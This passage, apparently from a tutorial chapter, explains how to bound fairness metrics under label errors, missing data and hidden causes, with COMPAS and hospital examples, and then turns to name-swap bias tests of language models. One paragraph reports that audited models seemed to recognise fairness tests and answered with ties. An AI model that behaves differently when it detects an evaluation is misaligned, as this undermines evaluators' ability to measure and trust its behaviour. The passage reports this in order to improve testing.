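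With these outcomes the deployer can test each arrow. Schrouff and colleagues warn that the power of their tests depends on the amount of data, so finding no difference in a small sample does not show that an arrow is absent. Singh and colleagues point out that for most metrics the key assumption can't be tested without outcomes from the target population. The condition for demographic parity is the exception, because it involves only features and groups.

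The deployer should withhold the claim that a fairness result holds at the new site if any of the following is true:

- The setting may directly affect the outcome or its recording in a way that the chosen metric does not tolerate, and there are no local outcomes to check.
- Some group at the new site has many members unlike anyone in the source data.
- The tests find several arrows at once, and the deployer has no local estimate of the gap.
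- The bounds include a gap that the deployer would consider unacceptable.

In these cases, the silent trial can continue until there are enough outcomes to measure the gap locally.

A claim that is true at first may also stop being true over time. *Emerging algorithmic bias* used data from 1.7 million operations on American veterans to track models that were trained on 2013 data to predict deaths, readmissions and pneumonia. The models' fairness gaps by race and sex changed over the following decade. Updating the models to keep them accurate for the whole population restored fairness in some periods of drift but widened the gaps in others, so hospitals need to measure the gaps again after every update.

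## Setting bounds when the assumptions cannot be defended

Every step so far has needed causal assumptions, for example that doctors miss cases at random or that loan officers recorded everything they acted on. Often nobody can defend them. The machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton criticised the whole approach for this in a talk that Jessica Hullman (2023) described in *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem*. Lipton found causal methods elegant but thought their promise partly illusory, because they need assumptions that nobody can back up when there are many variables and no experiment. The hard question about society remains, because someone must still decide which causal assumptions to put in the graph.

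The statistician Andrew Gelman raised a more specific objection to graphical methods in *Examples of the use of hierarchical modeling to generalize to new settings* (2012). These methods derive conditional independences from the arrows that a graph leaves out, but Gelman wrote that there is "little to no conditional independence" in the problems he works on, such as voting and toxicology. He prefers to model how much settings differ. If he has only two settings, too few to estimate that variation, he uses a reasonable guess for it.

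Gelman was debating Elias Bareinboim, whose replies he published in *Long discussion about causal inference and the use of hierarchical models*. Bareinboim's main point was that no method can reach causal conclusions without causal assumptions, so the only choice is whether to state them. A lender that calculates a true positive rate from its ledger has already assumed that the ledger is right, and stating that assumption lets other people challenge it. Gelman was also happy to state his assumptions, and the two disagreed mostly about what form the assumptions should take.

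Some assumptions also have testable consequences. If neighbourhood affects repayment only through income, and the two share no hidden causes with repayment, borrowers with the same income should repay equally often in every neighbourhood. The lender can check this in its file, but it can't check the ledger for billing errors in the same way, because a wrong entry looks like a right one. Gelman argued similarly in the same exchange that any given dataset lets us test some assumptions and not others.

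An evaluator can still vary the assumptions that can't be tested, which is called sensitivity analysis. For example, instead of assuming that no labels are wrong, the evaluator can assume that at most 1% are, then 2%, and so on, and calculate the range of possible answers each time. This partly answers Gelman's objection, because the evaluator no longer has to assume that an influence is exactly zero, only that it is smaller than a stated amount. Lipton evidently sees some value in it too, since he co-wrote one of the main papers on sensitivity analysis for fairness metrics a year after Hullman's post.

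### A calculation by hand

In the earlier example of a disease that doctors under-record, the classifier flagged 350 of the 1,000 people in group 1. Of those 350, 189 had the disease on record, which gives a positive predictive value of 0.54. Suppose up to 50 of the 1,000 labels are wrong, in either direction. At worst, 50 of the 189 recorded cases do not have the disease, and the true value is 139/350, or 0.40. At best, 50 of the other 161 flagged people do have it, and the true value is 239/350, or 0.68.

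Now take a second group with identical figures and the same limit on errors. One group could be at the bottom of the range and the other at the top, so their true values could differ by 0.29 although the records show no difference at all. The other metrics work the same way:

| Metric | On record | Lowest | Highest | Largest possible gap between two groups with identical records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
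| Share flagged | 35% | 35% | 35% | 0 points |
| False positive rate | 22% (161/730) | 16% (111/680) | 27% (211/780) | 11 points |
| True positive rate | 70% (189/270) | 59% (189/320) | 86% (189/220) | 27 points |
| Positive predictive value | 54% (189/350) | 40% (139/350) | 68% (239/350) | 29 points |

Demographic parity doesn't change because it compares only the shares flagged, which don't depend on the labels. Missing outcomes don't affect it either. Liu and colleagues point out that with selective labels the data still determine the demographic parity gap, and only the accuracy of the decisions is uncertain. Missing people, however, can affect it. If 50 members of the group were absent from the file, the share flagged could be anything from 33% (350/1,050) to 38% (400/1,050).

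This stability isn't a good reason to prefer demographic parity. The metric doesn't account for who is ill, so it can't show a hospital whether its classifier finds the ill people in both groups.

We can also calculate how many labels would have to be wrong to remove the gap. In that example, group 2's recorded predictive value was 0.36 (126/350), 18 points below group 1's. It would take 32 wrong labels in each group, or about 3%, to remove the difference. An evaluator can therefore report a real gap if they trust the labels to within 1%, but not if they think 5% could be wrong. Doctors in the example had missed the disease in 3% of the people in group 1 and 12% of those in group 2, and the true predictive values were equal.

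### Searching all the causal models that fit

The algebra gets difficult when there are several defects at once, or when the evaluator wants to add an assumption about what causes the errors. Fawkes and colleagues, in *The Fragility of Fairness*, hand the problem to a computer:

1. Draw a causal graph of how the recorded data differ from the data the evaluator wants.
2. Choose a sensitivity parameter, such as the share of labels that are wrong or the share of people who are missing.
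3. Search all the causal models that match the graph, the data and the limit on the parameter for the smallest and largest values of the metric.

The evaluator needs only each person's group, decision and recorded outcome. The features can stay hidden.

With yes-or-no variables, searching the infinitely many possible causal models is manageable. Suppose that within a group, a person's record depends only on their true outcome and on unobserved factors. There are then four kinds of people: those whose record would be right whatever their true outcome, those whose record would always be wrong, those who would always be recorded as cases, and those who never would. The share of people of each kind defines a causal model of the record, so the computer searches over these shares. If the solver stops early, the bounds are still valid but wider than necessary.

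### Hidden reoffenders in the COMPAS data

Fawkes and colleagues first checked their method against bounds that Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) had derived algebraically in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*. The COMPAS data record only rearrest, so some people who reoffended are listed as if they hadn't. Fogliato and colleagues examine how these hidden reoffenders could affect the comparison between Black and white defendants. To keep the algebra short, they assume that nobody is arrested falsely and that the records for Black defendants are complete. They call these assumptions implausible and show in a supplement how to drop the second.

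Among white defendants, let $c$ be the share who were rearrested and whom the model had flagged, $m$ the share who were rearrested and whom it had missed, and $\alpha$ the share who are hidden reoffenders. The true false negative rate then satisfies

$$\frac{m}{m+c+\alpha}\;\le\;\text{FNR}\;\le\;\frac{m+\alpha}{m+c+\alpha}.$$

It is lowest if the model flagged all the hidden reoffenders and highest if it flagged none.

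ProPublica's analysis gave white defendants a false positive rate of 23% and a false negative rate of 48%. Suppose that police rearrested 400 of 1,000 white defendants, and that another 120 reoffended but escaped arrest:

| Metric, white defendants | On record | With 120 hidden reoffenders | The same, if hidden reoffenders resemble recorded ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 48% | 37% to 60% | 48% |
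| False positive rate | 23% | 4% to 29% | 16% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% to 95% | 78% |

For Black defendants the recorded false negative rate was 28% and the false positive rate was 45%. Both lie outside the ranges in the third column, so in this example hidden reoffending by white defendants can't fully account for the disparities that ProPublica reported. Fogliato and colleagues also found that equal true error rates were infeasible in the real data at the cutoff they used. When they set $\alpha$ to 12%, which makes the reoffending rates of the two races equal, most ways of dividing the hidden reoffenders between flagged and unflagged defendants made the disparities larger than the recorded ones.

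Under the paper's assumptions, at least one of the two error gaps must be as large as it looks. The true white false negative rate can be below 48% only if the model flagged more than 52% of the hidden reoffenders, and the true white false positive rate can be above 23% only if it flagged fewer than 23% of them, so the two can't both be true.

The company's defence is harder to sustain, because it rested partly on predictive parity, and in the example the true predictive value for white defendants could be anywhere from 60% to 95%. Predictive values that match for rearrest may not match for reoffending.

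### What one missing arrow can do

The automated bounds agreed with the algebra at every point that Fawkes and colleagues checked. They then removed the arrow from a defendant's features to the record. Without it, a reoffender's chance of being caught does not depend on their features, so the hidden reoffenders are like the recorded ones and the model flags 52% of both. The true false negative rate is then exactly 48%, however many people are hidden, instead of lying somewhere in a 23-point range (last column of the table).

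It is implausible that the arrow is missing, because a long criminal record raises a defendant's score and may also lead the police to look at that person first when a crime occurs. The analysis treats the features as hidden, so the arrow could not have been detected from its data. Fawkes and colleagues warn that an unrealistic assumption can give a false sense of security. They recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible and then adding more, to see which ones the conclusions depend on.

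### How fragile the metrics are on benchmark data

Fawkes and colleagues checked the standard fairness benchmark datasets for three such defects: proxy labels, selection, and policies, such as interest rates, that affect the outcome. They refer to 14 datasets in the paper but rate only 12 of them in the appendix. All 12 had at least one of the defects, and eight had all three.

These are judgements about how people collected the data and would use them, so they don't measure the size of the defects. For example, a bank's marketing data count as selected because the bank could reach only the customers who answered the phone. This selection may matter much less than the gap between arrests and crimes.

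The experiments suggest that even small defects in the data can make the upper bound on the gap uninformative. On the Adult census data, the researchers trained a predictor to satisfy equalized odds, then allowed up to 5% of the labels to be wrong and up to 5% of the population to be missing. The upper bound reached its maximum possible value, so the data could no longer rule out that the predictor was as unfair as this metric allows.

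Part of the explanation may be that the 5% refers to the whole population, whereas an error rate can concern only a small part of it. If women with high incomes made up 4% of the data, wrong labels on 5% of the data would be enough to cover every one of them.

Across the benchmark datasets, with three types of model trained to satisfy each of six metrics, demographic parity was the most robust on average. Equal false positive or false negative rates were more fragile. Equalized odds was more fragile still, because its gap is the larger of the false positive and false negative gaps, and predictive parity was the most fragile. The hand calculation above gave much the same order, but the order doesn't hold for every dataset. On the German credit and law school data, among others, equal false negative rates tended to be among the most fragile metrics, and equal positive predictive values did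 better.

The effects of different data defects aren't always additive. On the Adult dataset, label errors and people missing from the data together widened the range for false positive and false negative rates by roughly the sum of their separate effects, but for predictive parity the combined range was smaller than the sum.

### Choosing the limit and reading the result

The bounds depend on the limit that the evaluator sets on the share of wrong labels. The best way to choose this limit is to check some of the labels. If doctors re-examine a random sample of patients and find 3% of the records wrong, the evaluator can set the limit a little above 3% to allow for chance. Each group should have its own limit if possible, because a single limit of 5% on 1,000 people, 100 of whom belong to a minority, allows half of the minority's labels to be wrong.

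Unrecorded causes are harder to bound because nobody can sample them. Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding*, suggest comparing them with recorded ones. For example, a researcher who knows the field may be able to say that no hidden factor is likely to matter more than criminal history, and can then use the measured influence of criminal history as the limit. Gaebler and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their study of charging decisions.

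If even that is too much to claim, the evaluator can raise the parameter until the conclusion changes and report that value, like the 3% of labels above. Readers can then judge whether an error of that size is plausible. This is probably the most honest option, but it leaves the question unsettled if readers know no more than the evaluator.

Wide bounds don't show that a system is unfair. In the hand calculation, the gap between two groups with identical records could be anything from −29 to +29 points, so the evidence establishes neither predictive parity nor a violation of it. The gap reaches either extreme only if all 50 errors in each group fall on flagged people, and in opposite directions in the two groups. Fogliato and colleagues accept that such extreme cases may seem unlikely, but add that the data alone generally can't rule them out.

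The calculation shows which data would help. A positive predictive value depends only on the labels of the people flagged, so the hospital could determine it by re-examining those 350 people and not the other 650. To estimate a true positive rate, it would also need to examine some of the people the classifier did not flag.

### Bounds on counterfactual fairness

Even with perfect records, we could not observe what a model would have predicted for the same person in another group. Leaving aside whether race can be a cause, researchers usually estimate this by assuming that no hidden factor influences both a person's group and the rest of their record. Schröder and colleagues relax that assumption. They split the association between race and a predicted prison sentence into a direct effect, an indirect effect through criminal history, and a spurious part due to common causes, and derive bounds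 on each.

In its simplest version, the sensitivity parameter $\Gamma$ limits how far a hidden factor, such as family background, could shift the odds that a person with a given record belongs to one group rather than the other. With $\Gamma=1$, the hidden factor can't shift the odds at all, and with $\Gamma=2$, it can at most double or halve them.

They also train "robust" models, which keep even the worst case within a chosen limit. On simulated data with a hidden common cause, an ordinary model had a direct effect of 6 to 14 percentage points. A model designed to be fair assuming no hidden causes still had an average effect of 5 to 6 points, though this varied a lot between runs. The robust model had an effect of 0 to 1 point. The researchers then predicted drug offenders' sentences using a survey of American prisoners. The ordinary model predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders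 than for white ones, while the robust model predicted similar sentences for both groups. Nobody knows the true effects in the survey, so this shows that the method changes the predictions but not that it makes them fair.

Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, set bounds without asking the evaluator for a sensitivity parameter. An algorithm learns from the data which causal graphs are possible, and the researchers discard those that conflict with what they know. They then sample many causal models that fit the remaining graphs and report the range that contains 95% of the results. In a simulation with 50,000 records, the ranges for all three effects contained the true values.

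On the COMPAS data, they looked at the chance of a score above 5 out of 10:

- **Race:** the direct and indirect effects are zero, and the spurious part is between 23 and 28 points.
- **Age:** the direct effect of being over 30 is between −24 and 0 points.
- **Sex:** the direct effect is zero, and the indirect effect is between −6 and 17 points.

The result for race looks precise almost entirely because of what the graph assumes. The graph has no path of arrows from race to the score, which rules out both a direct influence and one that runs through the criminal record. The three parts must add up to the total 25-point difference between Black and other defendants, so with two of them fixed at zero, the third must be 25 points, give or take sampling error. The finding that COMPAS is counterfactually fair with respect to race also follows from the missing path. Anyone who thinks that police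 arrest some people more readily because they are Black would draw an arrow from race to prior offences and get a different answer.

Another reason for caution about the 95% ranges is that when the data don't determine an effect, more data won't narrow the possible values to a point, and how the samples spread across those values depends on the starting assumptions. Bareinboim himself had pressed this point on Gelman in their 2012 exchange. Some values outside a 95% range may therefore be consistent with the data. Rho and colleagues note that keeping all the samples approximates the worst case, and an evaluator who wants strict bounds should do that.

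### Testing fairness practices on altered data

Developers also rely on general advice, such as leaving out a protected attribute or adjusting the cutoffs after training. Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, test whether such advice still holds after small changes to the data. They learn a causal graph from a dataset and, where the algorithm can't determine an arrow's direction, try both. They then generate new datasets from each version of the graph and search for cases where a practice helps in one dataset but harms in another.

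On the Adult data, leaving out gender narrowed the gap in true positive rates under one graph and widened it under another. The effect of leaving out ordinary features also depended on the graph. When gender influenced occupation, leaving out working hours and marital status widened the gap by 15 points. With that arrow reversed, leaving out features narrowed the gap in every case tested, by up to 13 points. One standard method for adjusting a finished model was robust in only 5 of 15 combinations of dataset and model, and another in only 2. The effects of choosing features varied much less on the original datasets alone.

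A developer can't use these counts to estimate how often a practice will fail in use, because the search was designed to find failures. The altered datasets may also be less realistic than they seem. An arrow from occupation to gender makes sense only if "gender" means something like how society perceives a person, as Monjezi and colleagues suggest. Graphs that can't be distinguished from the data can in principle produce exactly the same data, so some of the differences probably come from the simple linear models used to generate the records. The method also assumes that there are no hidden common causes, the assumption that Schröder and colleagues set out to relax. The method is more useful as a stress test. If a fix works in one version of the data but makes things worse in another, the developer should measure its effect on fresh data before relying on it.

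## Applying the steps to language models

The systems discussed so far take a fixed set of inputs and return a decision or a score. A language model takes any text, called a prompt, and writes a reply. People may ask a chatbot for salary advice, a diagnosis or a bedtime story, so there is no fixed population of inputs. Often there is also no true outcome to check the reply against. A lender can see whether a borrower repays, but no later event reveals what the right cover letter would have been. However, an evaluator can rerun a language model at will. A lender never sees how a refused applicant would have repaid, but anyone can send a model the same prompt under two names and read both replies.

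Employers also use language models to screen job applicants, which is closer to the lender's case. An employer knows who applied but sees job performance only for the people it hires, so its labels are selective.

### The name-swap test

The most common fairness test for language models copies the résumé experiments on human employers. The evaluator writes a prompt, inserts names typical of different groups and compares the outputs. Let $Y_i(n)$ be the output for prompt $i$ with name $n$, scored as a number. Over $k$ prompts, the average effect of replacing name $m$ with name $n$ is

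$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl[Y_i(n)-Y_i(m)\bigr].$$

The evaluator observes both potential outcomes, so they don't need to assume ignorability. An employer who received one résumé under two names might notice, but a language model keeps no record of the first request unless the product stores it.

Replies can still differ for reasons other than the name because many models choose their words partly at random. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a test in which a clinical system changed its action in 8.7% of reruns of an unchanged prompt. If evaluators counted every changed answer as bias, a system that ignored names would appear biased. They should also rerun each prompt under the same name and check whether changing the name alters the answer more often than rerunning does.

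In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) made this comparison using nearly a million résumé summaries written by four models. The average length and tone of the summaries barely differed between groups, but the wording varied slightly more across names than across reruns. When another language model made hiring judgements from the summaries, some individual results changed with the name, though not consistently against any group. Individual results can therefore be unstable even when the average gap between groups is close to zero.

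The names must also be balanced across the applications. In one part of *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found that rewording the instructions seemed to put Black applicants 0.32 points behind on a five-point scale. But the Black-sounding names in that part were on weaker applications. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the difference was 0.01 points.

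### Recent tests on hiring

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs. For each advertisement they created four pairs of candidates who differed only in having a white- or Black-sounding name, which made 24,024 pairs. The model read one candidate at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to a telephone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted only the white-sounding candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-sounding one in 443, a gap of 510 in 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. Some results from newer models were:

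| Model | Released | Acceptance rate, white-sounding minus Black-sounding names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16 points (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 points (not significant) |

Of the 13 newer models, nine significantly favoured Black-sounding names and none significantly favoured white-sounding ones. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in training reversed the bias. Their evidence for a reversal over time is weak, because it rests on a single model from 2023. But there is some independent evidence that training affects bias. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study from OpenAI, found that harmful gender stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times rarer after the last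 stage of training than before it.

Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applicants, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked four applicants at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple testing. Shortlisting rates for Black- and white-sounding names differed by 0.2 percentage points, and the confidence interval excluded a gap of more than about half a percentage point. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places. This effect was at least comparable to any effect of race in the rankings, so evaluators should randomise the order of applicants.

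The models also seemed to recognise obvious tests. When given four applications that differed only in name, they always declared a tie, and when the researchers asked what the request was for, they usually called it a fairness or bias test. But they also declared ties when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so a tie does not show how they treat race. The researchers therefore based their ranking results on applications of varying quality, which looked less like a test.

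Both studies tested Qwen3.5-397B. In the first, it favoured Black-sounding names by 1.04 points, while the second found almost no gap across its five models combined. Both results can be right, because the first study used thousands of advertisements and the second used only 12 basic applications for each type of decision.

### What a name signals

As in the résumé experiments, randomising the name identifies only the effect of the name. To call it an effect of race, the evaluator must assume that the name signals only race. Names can suggest age and religion too, and *AgentFairBench* (2026) does not interpret its results for Hispanic names as effects of race because these names also suggest immigration status. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) give the example of María Quispe, a name that signals both ethnicity and social class in Chile. They recommend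 treating the effect of a name as a response to everything the name signals.

A model may associate a name with class as well as race, so a gap measured with one name may not generalise to Black applicants with other names. Using several names per group, with different class associations, would show whether the gap persists.

As with human employers, finding no difference may mean only that the model did not associate the names with any race. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, asked three models to infer users' race from their prompts. GPT-5.2 identified 99% of users whose prompts described them as Black, but only 9% to 36% of those with typically Black names, depending on the list of names. A model's answers about a user's race are only a rough guide to what influences its other replies.

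The same study compared names with explicit labels, dialect and earlier conversations in 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two of these cues led to clearly opposite conclusions about which race got the more favourable outcome. One model, OLMo 2, never inferred that people writing in African American English were Black, yet it showed the largest gaps for dialect. It may have been reacting to the grammar or the informal style. A company whose users write in dialect therefore can't rely on a test that changes only their names.

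### Whether the score measures harm

Most chatbot replies are free text, which is harder to compare than a yes-or-no answer. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for such cases, CAFFE. The tester specifies the purpose of the prompt, any earlier conversation, the model's settings and how similar two replies must be to count as fair. CAFFE then uses a collection of 1,508 stereotypes to generate pairs of prompts that differ only in the group they mention. The tester sends them to the model, and CAFFE marks a pair as failed if the replies are less similar than the tester required.

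The failure rate depends heavily on the similarity measure. With a threshold of 0.9, a method that compares patterns of word use marked 75% of 10,858 pairs of replies from GPT-4o mini as failures, while one based on the language model BERT marked no more than about 6%. The researchers chose the first method because it detected the most "fairness bugs". This is a weak reason, since they had no independent record of which replies were unfair. The same objection applies to their finding that CAFFE detects more violations than an earlier framework.

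One prompt asks how emotional sensitivity affects the lives of gay men, and its pair asks the same about straight men. A good answer about gay men might discuss homophobia, which would make the replies less similar without making either unfair. Conversely, two replies about salary could be almost identical except that one recommends asking for $10,000 less. Parziale and colleagues acknowledge that replies can differ appropriately and that subtle bias can go undetected, and they leave the final judgement to the tester. CAFFE can help a tester find replies worth reading, but its failure rate does not measure how often a model treats people unfairly.

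Eloundou and colleagues tried to measure harm more directly by having GPT-4o judge whether a pair of replies reinforced a harmful stereotype. They subtracted cases where the stereotype ran the other way, so that random differences would cancel out. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.86 for gender but only 0.34 for comparisons between Hispanic and white names, so the findings about Hispanic users are much weaker evidence.

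*Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) surveys such problems in causal terms. When an evaluator compares models, the prompt is a possible confounder, the choice of model is the treatment, and the annotation, a rating by a person or another model, is the outcome. If an automated judge favours long replies and there are no reliable human ratings, the data do not identify which model is more useful. Having the same judge rate more replies would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

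A small sample rated by people can correct the judge. If the judge gives reply $i$ the score $f_i$ and a person gives it $h_i$, the simplest version of the correction is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(h_j-f_j),$$

where the first sum covers all $N$ replies and the second a random sample of $n$. Like the doubly robust estimator for selective labels, it adds a correction to a prediction.

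Suppose the judge rates 60% of 10,000 replies to women as useful. People check 500 of the replies, including 300 that the judge rated useful. They reject 40 of those 300 and accept 10 that the judge had rejected, so they rate 270 of the 500 as useful, or 54%. The judge's figure for this sample is 6 points too high, so the corrected figure for all 10,000 replies is 54%, with a margin of error of about 3 points. The 500 human ratings alone would give the same figure, but with a margin of more than 4 points.

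If the judge also rates 60% of replies to men as useful, and people confirm that figure, there is a 6-point gap that the judge's ratings do not show. The evaluator therefore needs a human-rated sample from each group. The correction also assumes that the human ratings are right, but annotators can share a bias.

### Whether the test prompts resemble real ones

The prompt is a confounder when models receive different prompts. Suppose a company sends most of its hard questions to a larger model, which answers 70% of hard questions and 95% of easy ones well. A smaller model answers 60% of the hard questions it receives and 90% of the easy ones well. If 80% of the larger model's questions are hard but only 20% of the smaller model's are, their overall success rates are 75% and 84%, so the larger model looks worse even though it does better on both kinds of question.

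In a name-swap test, the treatment is the name, and every prompt appears with every name, so the prompt can't confound the comparison. But the effect of a name may differ between types of prompt, and the average then depends on how common each type is. For example, an employer might test a screening model mostly on office jobs and then use it mostly for warehouse jobs:

| Type of prompt | Acceptance gap, white-sounding minus Black-sounding names | Share of test | Share of actual use |
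|---|---|---|---|
| Office jobs | +4 points | 80% | 30% |
| Warehouse jobs | −3 points | 20% | 70% |
| Average gap | | +2.6 points | −0.9 points |

The test measures both effects correctly, but its average has the wrong sign for the employer's mix of jobs. Reweighting the effects to match that mix corrects the average if each effect is the same in use as in the test. Transferring any result to a new population requires the same condition. If the employer doesn't know its mix, it can still conclude that the average gap lies between −3 and +4 points, provided it uses the model only for these two types of job.

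*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* used real requests to ChatGPT. On random requests, its judge found harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 1 in 1,000 pairs of replies, but the rate was above 2% when GPT-3.5-turbo wrote stories. The researchers could replay only the first message of each conversation, because a different reply might have led the user to write something else next.

Contrived tests may not rank models correctly by bias. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) found that the model that appeared least biased on such tests was no more likely than a randomly chosen one to be the least biased on more realistic writing tasks. Results for different realistic tasks were also largely uncorrelated, so a company can't assume that a model that treats names equally in one task will do so in another.

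In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review the construct validity of 445 language model benchmarks, on subjects from reasoning to safety. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and about 17% had any test items chosen at random. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53% presented evidence that they measured what they were meant to. Of the benchmarks that defined their subject, 48% had a contested definition, as with "harmlessness". The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out newer benchmarks and those that companies published elsewhere.

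### Claims about a deployed product

A name-swap test supports some claims about a product directly, while others require data from actual use:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Changing the name changes the output on these prompts | A name-swap test of the product as people use it, with reruns |
| A new version reacts less to names on these prompts | The same test on both versions |
| Names put one group at a disadvantage on average | The test, plus the mix of prompts in actual use |
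| The product works equally well for each group | Real prompts from each group, and a valid measure of the outcome |

Testing the product as people use it matters because its settings can have large effects. Across 24 combinations of models and settings, Young and Matthews found that the share of replies giving the same white male patients the higher opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%. They detected no bias against Black patients, but part of their study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions. In the OpenAI study, harmful stereotypes were about twice as common when a name was stored in ChatGPT's memory feature as when it was in the user's custom instructions.

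No name-swap test can establish the last claim in the table, because people from different groups differ in the prompts and résumés they send as well as in their names. Like the lender's rule about stable addresses, a screening model that ignores names can still reject good applicants from one group. To detect this, the employer would need to know how applicants perform in the job, including some whom the model would reject.

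A reproducible difference on a realistic prompt is enough to show that the product can treat people differently because of their names. Estimating how many people this affects requires usage records, which outside auditors rarely have. But auditors can publish the gap for each type of prompt, so the company, or a regulator with access to its records, can calculate the average gap in actual use.
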